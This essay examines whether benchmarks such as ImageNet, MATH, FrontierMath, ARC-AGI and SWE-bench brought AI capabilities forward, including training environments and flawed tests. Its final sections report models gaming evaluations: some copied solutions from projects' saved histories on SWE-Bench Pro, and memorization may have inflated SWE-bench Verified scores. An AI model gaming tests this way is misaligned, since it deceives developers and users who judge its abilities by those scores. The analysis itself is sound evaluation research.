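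Researchers could also get fast feedback on a neural network from tests smaller than ImageNet. Krizhevsky's team checked parts of its design on CIFAR-10, which is a small fraction of ImageNet's size. A small network with a simpler type of artificial neuron reached a given training error there six times faster than one with the standard type. The team writes that with the standard type it could not have experimented with networks as large as those it used.

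### The contest that convinced skeptics

Most computer vision researchers believed that a vision system had to be designed carefully by hand by people who understood the task. In the discussion edited by Goldblum and colleagues, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton recalls practitioners saying that one great hand-made feature mattered far more than the choice of learning algorithm. At about the time of AlexNet's win, the leading vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, the conference's reason was that the paper used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. One prominent skeptic had told Hinton that vision researchers would be convinced only by results on the real-world photographs they used themselves.

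Because of this resistance, Andrew Gordon Wilson thinks deep learning might have taken many more years to gain acceptance without widely understood benchmarks, and suggests it might still not have done so by 2023. Wilson says that deep learning carried a stigma, and that it took striking results on such a benchmark to start changing minds. Wilson's claim is about academic benchmarks in general, with ImageNet as the example. If ImageNet had never existed, neural networks could still have won on other benchmarks.

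Vision researchers changed their methods very quickly. The contest attracted 24 teams in 2013, more than the 21 of the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. Nine of them beat AlexNet's 2012 score on the same test images. Oxford's group cut its error from 27.0% to 15.2%, and Amsterdam's from 29.6% to 14.3%. Krizhevsky's team had helped by publishing its code for running convolutional networks on graphics chips.

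The change was slower across machine learning as a whole. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at one of two leading conferences between 2003 and 2012. They compared the text of each researcher's new and older papers to score, from 0 to 100, how closely the researcher stuck to earlier work. Before 2013, this persistence made practically no difference to citations. From 2013 on, researchers who scored ten points higher ranked nearly two percentile points lower in citations. Researchers who were already successful adapted more slowly.

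We would expect this if the field had begun to reward deep learning. But Bao and colleagues treat AlexNet as the start of the shift, and their data can't separate AlexNet's influence from that of faster chips or successes in other areas. The contest's records are better evidence because the same groups took the same test before and after AlexNet.

The live contest probably mattered less than the result. Krizhevsky's team also ran AlexNet on the 2010 test images, whose answers were public by then, and got an error of 17.0%, against 28.2% for the 2010 winner. A paper with only that comparison would have been hard to dismiss, although readers would have had to trust that the team hadn't tuned its network to the published answers. *Academic competitions*, a 2023 survey, similarly calls the contest a catalyst and test bed for deep learning but says that it did not provoke the technical advances.

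The quick switch to neural networks in computer vision also suggests that the ImageNet contest was less essential than it looks. Groups that adopted them within a year of AlexNet could presumably have done so as quickly after another convincing demonstration. The time the contest saved then depends on how long they would have waited for one.

### Neural networks were already winning elsewhere

Deep networks had a comparable success in speech recognition a year before AlexNet. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) cut the share of words transcribed incorrectly on a standard test of telephone calls from 27.4% to 18.5%. That is a reduction of about a third, close to the 37% gap between AlexNet's error and the runner-up's. An earlier version of the method, trained on tens of hours of speech, had reduced errors by 16%, whereas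 Seide and colleagues used more than 300 hours and a larger model. Speech researchers could therefore already see that deep networks did well with more data.

Neural networks were also setting records in image recognition. In February 2012, months before AlexNet's win, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported that its networks misread 0.23% of MNIST's digits, close to the human rate of about 0.2%. The networks lowered the best error rate on CIFAR-10 from 18.5% to 11.2%. On photographs of traffic signs, their error rate was 0.54%, about half the human rate and a third of the next-best program's.

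The Chinese Academy of Sciences had collected more than a million samples of 3,755 handwritten Chinese characters, nearly as many images as ImageNet's contest used and in more categories. Cireşan and colleagues cut the best error on one version of this recognition task from 10.0% to 6.5%. So by early 2012 a deep network had already clearly won on a large labeled dataset, but this did not convince vision researchers. They regarded MNIST and CIFAR-10 as toy problems, and a single written character is much simpler than a photograph of a cluttered room. This is good evidence that ImageNet's photographs persuaded people in a way that the existing alternatives had not.

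All these earlier successes were also measured on shared tests. They make ImageNet look easier to replace, but they don't show that deep learning would have advanced as quickly without any benchmarks.

Faster hardware made another success more likely each year. Cireşan and colleagues compare a processor from 1991 with one from 2011 and estimate that computers had become more than 60,000 times faster, which implies a doubling about every 15 months. Well-written code for graphics chips could run another 50 to 100 times faster. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* argues that AlexNet would have been impossible without CUDA, a platform announced in 2006 that let researchers use Nvidia's graphics chips for other calculations. By 2012, Krizhevsky's team could train AlexNet in five to six days on two graphics cards. Many university groups could have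 afforded those cards, and a group that tried a year or two later would have had faster ones.

### What progress on ImageNet meant elsewhere

Reaching high ImageNet scores earlier would have mattered little if models had only learned the peculiarities of its pictures. Ben Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell on the new images, so the published scores had overstated how well models would do on fresh pictures. But the models kept their order, as we would expect if the improvements were real.

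The same was true for other image tasks. Hardt reports that models that did better on ImageNet also did better on many other datasets, although their exact accuracy did not carry over, even between similar datasets. ImageNet's images were also useful for training models to do other tasks. In the 2014 detection contest, most teams in the track that allowed outside data trained on the images from the main contest. So an earlier advance on ImageNet probably brought forward other computer vision abilities.

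ImageNet also gave researchers a fixed level of performance for measuring efficiency. Researchers at OpenAI calculated that matching AlexNet took 44 times less training compute in 2019 than in 2012. By their estimate, the compute needed halved every 16 months. This is a compute-equivalent gain at one level of accuracy, and it doesn't measure how much of the improvement ImageNet caused. Some of the ideas came from teams competing in the contest, but researchers would have had commercial reasons to make image recognition more efficient anyway.

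The 44-fold gain shows how much AlexNet could be improved. If the first success on photographs had come two years later, many of these refinements would probably have come later too, because fewer people would have been working on such networks in the meantime. Faster chips would have made up for some of the delay by letting researchers test ideas more quickly.

### How much time did ImageNet save?

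Nobody has measured ImageNet's contribution, so any answer is a judgement about what would have happened without it. If the dataset had existed but nobody had held the 2012 contest, deep learning would probably have been delayed by less than a year. Krizhevsky's team could have published its result on the 2010 images, and several other groups had the skills to train a similar network by 2013.

It is harder to judge what would have happened without the dataset. Researchers would have had to wait for another large set of photographs, and without ImageNet's example, the sets that appeared in 2014 might have come later or been smaller. But evidence that deep learning worked was accumulating from speech, traffic signs and handwriting, and training was getting cheaper. ImageNet probably brought deep learning's success in image recognition forward by one to four years, most likely about two.

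For deep learning as a whole, a delay of six months to two years without ImageNet seems more reasonable. Speech researchers already had strong results with neural networks, which would have given companies a reason to invest in them and in the chips to run them. The delay would have been much longer only if nobody had built another large photograph collection for most of the decade and vision researchers had kept ignoring neural networks' results in neighboring fields.

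## Did hard mathematics and reasoning benchmarks bring those abilities forward?

ImageNet helped partly because large collections of labeled photographs were scarce. Mathematics never had that shortage, because textbooks, contests and websites hold many thousands of problems with known answers. A computer can also often check an answer at once. A mathematics benchmark therefore saves researchers much time only if it provides more than a supply of problems.

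Most of the best-known tests of mathematics and reasoning were nearly impossible for language models at first, but scores later rose quickly.

| Benchmark | Released | Task | First scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Infer a rule from a few pairs of colored grids | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| MATH | March 2021 | Solve high-school contest problems | 3.0% to 6.9% | 94.8% on 500 of the problems (o1, September 2024) |
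| GSM8K | October 2021 | Solve grade-school word problems | Up to about 55% | 92% (GPT-4, March 2023) |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | Solve unpublished problems, up to research level | Under 2% | 98% on the hardest tier (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Answer expert questions in many subjects | Under 10% | 56.8% (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Work out the rules of unfamiliar games | Under 1% | 62.7%, or 99.9% with OpenAI's own software (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

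The scores from before 2025 are now history, and GSM8K and MATH are both saturated.

### Training problems with worked solutions

MATH and GSM8K, like ImageNet, each came with a training set. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected 12,500 problems for MATH, mostly from American school contests, and assigned 7,500 of them to training (*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, 2021). Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues paid people to write 8,500 easier problems for GSM8K, and assigned 7,500 to training (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021). Every problem in both sets has a worked solution, so developers can train a model on the reasoning as well as the answer.

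Hendrycks and colleagues wanted scores to rise, so they also released training material consisting of more than 100,000 exercises from Khan Academy, a teaching website, and about 5 million computer-generated ones. A small model trained on this material performed about as well as one 130 times larger, but both solved only roughly 5% of the problems. They calculated that if scores kept rising with model size at the same rate, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. They concluded that larger models alone would not be enough, and called on other researchers to develop better algorithms.

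Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI proposed using a second model, a verifier, to choose among a model's solutions. They trained the first model on GSM8K's training problems, had it attempt each problem 100 times, and marked every attempt right or wrong by its final answer. The verifier learned from these marks to predict whether a solution was correct. To answer a new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked the one it rated highest. This raised scores about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

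A model 30 times larger needs about 30 times the compute to train on the same text. If compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, developers would wait about two years for that much. The verifier saves less than two years, because the model has to write 100 solutions to every problem and the verifier has to read them all. The idea didn't depend on GSM8K either, since Cobbe and colleagues note that another team was working on a similar method for word problems at the same time.

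Later developers used the GSM8K and MATH training sets directly. According to its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI included problems from both in the model's training data to improve its mathematics, though they made up a tiny fraction of the total. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model attempt each of about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH several times. Training then reinforced the attempts that scored better than the others on the same question, and accuracy on MATH rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. DeepSeek used the same algorithm to train R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. For R1's mathematics problems, it stopped using a trained verifier and compared each final answer with the known one.

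GSM8K and MATH therefore contributed to today's reasoning models. But DeepSeek used 144,000 questions, nearly ten times as many as the two training sets contain, so it must have found or made most of them elsewhere and could presumably have managed without the benchmarks' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues say that many of MATH's problems were already on a public website, and OpenAI would have had GSM8K's problems even if it had kept them private. The benchmarks probably saved the leading companies three to six months. They perhaps saved a year for universities and smaller companies, which would have struggled to pay for thousands of carefully written solutions.

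### Three years ahead of the forecasts

Progress on MATH was much faster than almost anyone expected. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had built the benchmark, paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on MATH and three other tests. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that they predicted 12.7% on MATH for June 2022 and just over 50% for June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so models reached the 2025 forecast about three years early. Another team of forecasters, whom Steinhardt chose for their record, had thought a score that high fairly unlikely even by 2026.

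Google published the 50.3% result, from its Minerva model, on the date the forecast was for. If it had published a day later, the record on that date would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have seemed too optimistic. So luck explains part of the size of the error on that date, but not the three-year gap.

Google's Minerva made the largest single jump in MATH's history. Google built it by training an existing language model further on 26 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text, and showed it four worked examples with each question. The benchmark's training problems contributed almost nothing, since Google didn't train Minerva on MATH's problems. Minerva had 540 billion parameters, while the trend line had implied 10³⁵ for a lower score. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that size alone would not be enough, but much of the solution turned out to be more mathematical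 text, which Google could find on the web. MATH may still have helped by giving Google a difficult target.

The next record did rely on the training problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI had GPT-4 write solutions to them and trained the model on those that reached the right answer. The model scored 69.6%. OpenAI meant this step only to teach the model a format, but Steinhardt suspects in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that it also improved accuracy, because a similar technique had raised another model's GSM8K score from 74% to 82%. OpenAI also trained a verifier to judge each step of a solution. The verifier added about ten points, but Steinhardt excluded that result because OpenAI had used data that his forecast's rules did not allow. The data included 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems, and the remaining 500 became the subset on which developers tested later models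 such as o1.

The missed forecasts are not evidence that MATH sped up progress. The forecasters knew the benchmark existed, so their predictions already included whatever effect they expected it to have. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, predicting 57.1% when models reached about 68%. Steinhardt attributes later progress on MMLU mainly to larger models, not to work aimed at the test. His own forecasts for 2023 were much closer, with the MATH result slightly below his median.

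### OpenAI's undisclosed role in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a harder test that, unlike MATH, has no public training set. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, after more than 60 mathematicians had written original problems. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model must return an exact answer, such as a whole number, that a program can check. Epoch AI kept nearly all the problems unpublished so that developers could not train on them. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

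On December 20, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 25.2% on Epoch AI's math benchmark. The same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that many of the mathematicians who contributed to the benchmark had believed only Epoch AI would use their work. An Epoch AI contractor complained publicly in January.

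Epoch AI then explained the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalizing. Epoch AI could test any company's models, but it could not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch AI had approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to pay, and Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had funded a pilot.

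According to Epoch AI, its contract required OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before o3 was announced. The contract did allow Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but it failed to do so consistently. Tamay Besiroglu, its associate director, apologized and said Epoch AI should have pushed harder to be open with the mathematicians.

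Critics raised two nearly opposite concerns. Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic of the industry, told Fortune that OpenAI had made o3 look closer to human-level intelligence than it was. He wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained on the problems directly or indirectly, as Meyer reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (2025). People worried about fast AI progress thought that the problems might make OpenAI's models better, and that mathematicians who believed they were helping to build a warning system had unknowingly helped to advance AI. If training on the problems had only inflated the score, there would have been little real progress to worry about.

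Having a copy of the benchmark could speed up OpenAI's progress even if OpenAI never trained on the problems. If Epoch AI ran the test, OpenAI would learn one score for each finished model. With its own copy, OpenAI could test dozens of small models, see which design was best at difficult mathematics, and use that design for the large model. The worked solutions could also help it judge whether a model's reasoning was sound. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Such an agreement is hard to enforce, and even if OpenAI kept it, it could still use the scores to choose between designs.

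In a statement quoted by Effective Altruism Forum user bruce, OpenAI's staff said that FrontierMath data had not guided the development of o1 or o3 "at all". They said they had downloaded the problems long after fixing o3's training data, and had looked at o3's FrontierMath results only after choosing the final version. This is believable, since the problems were only a few months old. But the denial doesn't cover later models, and OpenAI had plenty of time to use the problems in developing those.

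Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out problems. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it scored about 10%. The earlier score could still have been accurate, because the public version was a different model that used less compute on each answer. The problem set had also changed, from 180 problems in the November 2024 version to 290 in the February 2025 version, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. OpenAI had presented a single score from a version of o3 that nobody else could use, so outsiders had little to check.

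In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a corrected version from June, addressed errors in 42% of the original set and kept 338 problems. Any developer using the old version to compare designs would sometimes have penalized correct answers, so the test was a worse guide than its reputation suggested.

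Of FrontierMath's 338 problems, 43 belong to Tier 4, the research-level part. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on this tier. In September 2026, 22 months after the benchmark's announcement, Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that AI had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once and that Epoch AI considered the tier saturated.

OpenAI's access to FrontierMath probably brought its mathematical models forward by a few weeks, or at most a few months. OpenAI could have afforded to hire mathematicians itself, although some might have refused. The better evidence is that its rivals never had the 300 problems, yet Anthropic's models also helped produce major mathematical results, so the problems can't have been essential. The mathematicians who wrote the problems still had good reason to object, because they might have declined to contribute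 even to a small acceleration if someone had told them who was paying.

### An exam built from the questions that models failed

Humanity's Last Exam is broader than FrontierMath. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, built it with the data company Scale AI and released it in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote its 2,500 questions, which cover subjects from mathematics to ancient languages. They first tried their questions on the leading models of the time, and the organizers generally kept those that the models got wrong.

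This screening is much of the reason scores started low. A question could survive because a model happened to get it wrong, and the next model could get it right without being more capable overall. The early rise in scores therefore somewhat overstates how much models had improved. Some of the official answers are also unreliable. The research nonprofit FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions, so a model with a perfect score on those questions might be giving some wrong answers.

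The exam probably did less to speed up AI than MATH did. When it came out, companies were already training reasoning models on far larger collections of problems, and it was too varied to suggest a particular method. Its questions mostly have short answers that a program can check, but so do many textbook questions. It also gave companies a prominent number to put in their announcements.

### Did ARC's prizes change how leading models work?

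François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to change what AI researchers worked on. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet believed language models relied too heavily on what they had memorized, and wanted puzzles that rewarded learning something new from a few examples. From 2024, the ARC Prize offered more than $1 million to people who made progress and published their methods.

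For the first five years the benchmark had little visible effect on language models. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. In December 2024 a version of o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with much more compute. OpenAI had trained that version on three quarters of the public training puzzles, but the main change was that o3 had learned to reason at length before answering. OpenAI developed that ability largely on mathematics and programming, so the puzzles probably did little to cause the sudden improvement they measured.

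The contestants used different methods. Many successful entries in 2024 used test-time training, which briefly retrains a model on the examples in each puzzle before it answers. In their report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues describe the main theme as the refinement loop, in which a program proposes a solution, then repeatedly checks it against the examples and revises it. The best contest entry that year scored 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

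There is little public evidence that test-time training has spread from the contest into leading commercial models. Refinement loops are common in AI agents, but programmers were already having models write code, run it and fix the errors. Some of the loops that did well on ARC were built around commercial models, so the contestants borrowed from the companies at least as much as the companies borrowed from them. The prize seems to have influenced academic researchers and hobbyists more than the companies with the most capable models. However, companies rarely publish their methods, and four of them paid enough attention to ARC to report their models' scores on it in 2025.

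ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. Leading models scored under 1% at its release in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the contest's standard software, which passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). OpenAI calls the test saturated. The 37-point gap came from the software around the model, so OpenAI's score overstates how much the model had improved. Even so, a rise from under 1% to 62.7% in six months is far too fast for a research community to have formed around the games and passed its ideas on to companies.

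### Would checkable answers have been enough?

AI may have advanced quickly in mathematics because a computer can check the work. A company can train a model on a million problems of its own by rewarding correct answers, and it doesn't need a leaderboard to do so. On this view, companies would have carried out the training that raised benchmark scores even without these benchmarks.

Steinhardt's forecasts provide a rough test of this idea. One of the four benchmarks measured how well programs recognize CIFAR-10's tiny pictures after someone has altered them to cause mistakes. It had a public test, and a program can check the answers as easily as those in mathematics. Yet it was the only one of the four on which progress was slower than forecast. Progress was much faster than forecast on MATH and MMLU, where it was helped by the huge sums companies were spending on language models. So a public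 benchmark with checkable answers was not enough for fast progress without that investment.

Proofs are harder to check, because a correct final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, solves this by checking every step of an argument. Mathematicians have built a shared library of Lean results for their own use. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop that finished translating into Lean a proof of the prime number theorem, which gives the approximate number of primes below a given number. Later Lean users, including developers training AI, can build on the definitions and smaller results from such projects. Lean can check a proof of any statement written in it, while a benchmark covers only the problems its makers chose.

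Hendrycks and colleagues mention several benchmarks for computer-checked proofs that were older than MATH, so mathematics doesn't offer a clean comparison between an area with benchmarks and one without them. But checkable answers seem to explain most of why AI improved faster at mathematics than at, say, planning an event or writing good fiction. The benchmarks helped developers notice which training methods worked, but a company could have learned much of that from its own private tests.

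Benchmarks probably mattered most around 2021, when few people thought language models could learn serious mathematics. Steinhardt recalls someone saying that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. A surprising result on a respected public test, like AlexNet's, could change minds in a way that a company's private results could not. By the time FrontierMath appeared, nobody at the leading companies needed convincing that models could learn serious mathematics.

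### Results beyond any benchmark

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six new problems every year, so developers can't train on them in advance. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google solved five of the six. AFP reported in July 2026 that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores on the 2026 contest. Perfect scores leave no room for improvement on this test, and research mathematics has become the more interesting measure.

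In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes what followed. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. In October it released 706 significant results at once. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step is valid.

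Forecasters were again too cautious. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and a group of skilled forecasters had put the chance of another Millennium Prize Problem being solved by the end of 2026 at 10%.

No one could have predicted from benchmark scores that this would happen in November. GPT-6 Astra had already saturated FrontierMath's hardest tier in September. In June, the best model had answered only six or seven of the ten research-level questions in the second round of the First Proof test (Howlett, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, 2026).

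The famous proofs are also weak evidence of what a model can routinely do by itself. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite Tao's complaint that companies announce successes and not failures, and often don't disclose how much they spent or how much people helped. To correct for this, they built a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with no human help and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other models solved none.

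The problems in this benchmark were already targets, though the benchmark itself could become a new one for developers. Bloom chose the problems from 652 open ones on a public website, and mathematicians have kept similar lists for more than a century. A famous open problem now works much like a benchmark, because everyone agrees on the goal, Lean can check whether someone has reached it, and solving it brings far more publicity than any test score. Nobody posed these problems to measure AI, and AI researchers could not withdraw them. Not building another mathematics benchmark would therefore probably delay mathematical AI very little now, and certainly less than it would have in 2021.

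## What happens when a test becomes training material?

As in mathematics, a computer can check much of the work in programming. Programmers routinely write automatic tests for their software, and those tests work just as well on AI-written repairs. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, uses such tests for scoring. Its tasks come from 12 public software projects written in Python, and each task pairs a reported fault with the repair that the project's programmers made.

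According to OpenAI's description of the scoring, the model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The rest already pass and should keep passing; they catch fixes that break something else. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

### From a mark to a reward

A developer can turn such a task into a training environment with little extra work. The developer puts the project's code in a sealed-off workspace with tools for reading, editing and running it. The model then attempts the same repair many times, say 64. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. After each attempt, a program runs the tests and scores the attempt 1 if they all pass and 0 if they don't. Training then makes the model more likely to act as it did in the successful attempts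 and less likely to act as it did in the failed ones.

One common method compares each attempt's score with the average for that task. If 8 of 64 attempts pass, the average is 0.125. Each success counts for +0.875 and each failure for −0.125, so a rare success has a large effect. If all attempts pass or all fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

The tasks therefore have to be hard but not impossible. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at startups that build environments. Several wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that solves a task 2% of the time has about a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Benchmark builders aim for a similar range, so a benchmark that is hard enough to be informative is often about the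 right difficulty for training too.

### Why secrecy protects less than it used to

A multiple-choice exam like MMLU has a fixed list of questions and answers, and a model that has memorized them has little more to gain. An environment keeps producing new material because its tests can score repairs that nobody has written before. A developer can also save successful attempts and use them as worked examples for another model. *RL Environments at Scale* (Brown, 2025) describes tasks, tools and scoring as a reusable package for evaluating and training models and for generating data.

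In January 2026, a lead author on a METR study said that "anything automatically gradable can be an RL environment", meaning that it can be used for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training described above. The author explained that developers train models heavily on automatically scored tasks, so scores on such tasks tend to overestimate how well the models do in real use. To avoid this, test builders would have to make their tasks more realistic than the developers' own, which the author called hard.

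Keeping test tasks secret prevents a developer from training on them, but the developer can still make new tasks of the same kind. Researchers have published collections of practice tasks for software agents, including SWE-Gym in 2024 and R2E-Gym in 2025.

In *RSIBench-Data*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents each try to raise one model's scores on six benchmarks, three of which were versions of SWE-bench. Each agent had 16 hours and $500 of training per benchmark. The agent made training examples, saw how the newly trained model performed, and revised the examples. The rules kept the test tasks out of the training data.

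In 14 of the 24 combinations of agent and benchmark, a later attempt beat the agent's first. But in 23 cases the agents kept going after their best result, and 18 of those searches ended with a score below their best. Meng and colleagues tested each model only on the benchmark that the agent had targeted, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the model also got better at other software work. The experiment does show that a test can guide training even when nobody trains on its questions.

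### Who makes the tasks

AI companies now treat environments as a major input. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that large capability gains are coming from spending more compute on reinforcement learning. That compute is partly wasted without enough good tasks. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Nobody has published what Anthropic spent. The amount discussed is still much less than the cost of computing, since OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2026 was about $19 billion.

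Most of Barber and Denain's interviewees who gave a price said a single task costs $200 to $2,000. A very complex software task might cost $20,000, but that was rare. A copy of an ordinary website, on which a model can practise clicking and typing, costs about $20,000, and a detailed copy of the messaging program Slack costs about $300,000. A customer pays four or five times as much if the seller agrees not to sell the tasks to anyone else.

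These prices are easier to judge when compared with the cost of training on a task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 per training run, or $2,400 over five runs. A company would be foolish to save a few hundred dollars on a task and then spend $2,400 training on a faulty one. Mechanize sells environments, so it has a reason to argue that cheap ones are a bad buy, but its estimate is sound if its assumptions about attempt length and token price are correct.

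The sellers include specialized startups and older companies that used to sell human-labeled data. AI companies build many environments themselves, which lets them avoid paying the sellers' profit margins and keep their training priorities confidential. One startup founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies had recently brought substantially more of the work in-house. An employee of another startup estimated that customers asked for training environments 10 to 20 times as often as they asked for benchmarks.

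### How much a public benchmark adds

Public benchmarks supply a small part of this material. Replacing the 500 checked tasks in SWE-bench Verified would cost $100,000 to $1 million at the usual prices, which is at most 0.1% of the sum Anthropic reportedly discussed. Even at $20,000 a task, the set would cost $10 million, or 1% of that sum. A leading company that lost access to a public benchmark of this size could buy a replacement within its ordinary budget.

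Benchmarks matter more for smaller groups. Prime Intellect, where Brown works, has offered to pay people who build environments for others to use, and some of these environments reproduce well-known benchmarks. A university laboratory may have no other source of checked tasks. But smaller groups rarely have the compute to build the most capable models, so free tasks speed up new capabilities less when these groups use them than they would at a leading company, if it needed them.

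A benchmark can also show other people how to build a new kind of task. In May 2026 Meta released ProgramBench, in which an agent can run a finished program but can't read its code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The benchmark's 200 programs range from small utilities to the database program SQLite. *ProgramBench Vetted* describes 50 tasks that Vetto built on the same premise. It points out that such tasks are valuable for training because each has many separate checks and a partly working program can earn partial credit. Anyone can copy this idea, even if Meta keeps its own tasks secret.

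SWE-bench probably helped in the same way, by showing that the public history of software projects contains thousands of ready-made tasks with a way to score them. But programmers already routinely ran a project's tests on proposed repairs, and companies had strong commercial reasons to build AI that could program, so they would very likely have found the idea themselves. My best guess is that SWE-bench brought AI programming forward by one to four months, mostly before 2025, though I can't be more precise than that. Another public set of similar repairs would now save a leading company days or weeks. A benchmark could save more time in a field where nobody has yet worked out how to score the work automatically.

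### When the score rises more than the ability

All of this assumes that training on test-like tasks makes a model better at something people want. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a model's score as

s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is the model's real quality, ξ is a systematic error, ε is random noise and B is the benchmark's validity, meaning how well its questions separate the best models. A benchmark speeds up AI only if it makes q rise earlier. A model that has seen the answers gets a larger ξ and can score higher with the same q. In these equations, optimizing for a test makes its questions less informative but never makes the model better. That leaves out the possibility that worries people most, which is that practice for the test also improves real work.

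OpenAI's study of SWE-bench Verified gives an idea of how large the error can be. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks and keeping 500. It later audited 138 of the tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Most often, the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. One task required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so many correct repairs failed.

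A model that solved every other task and none of those 82 would score 83.6%. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, which left little room for honest improvement. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. They are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen over the previous six months. Some may have been lucky guesses, and earlier models may have solved some too, so we can't attribute the entire rise to memorization, but it could plausibly account for a large part.

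OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. Less than five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' saved histories.

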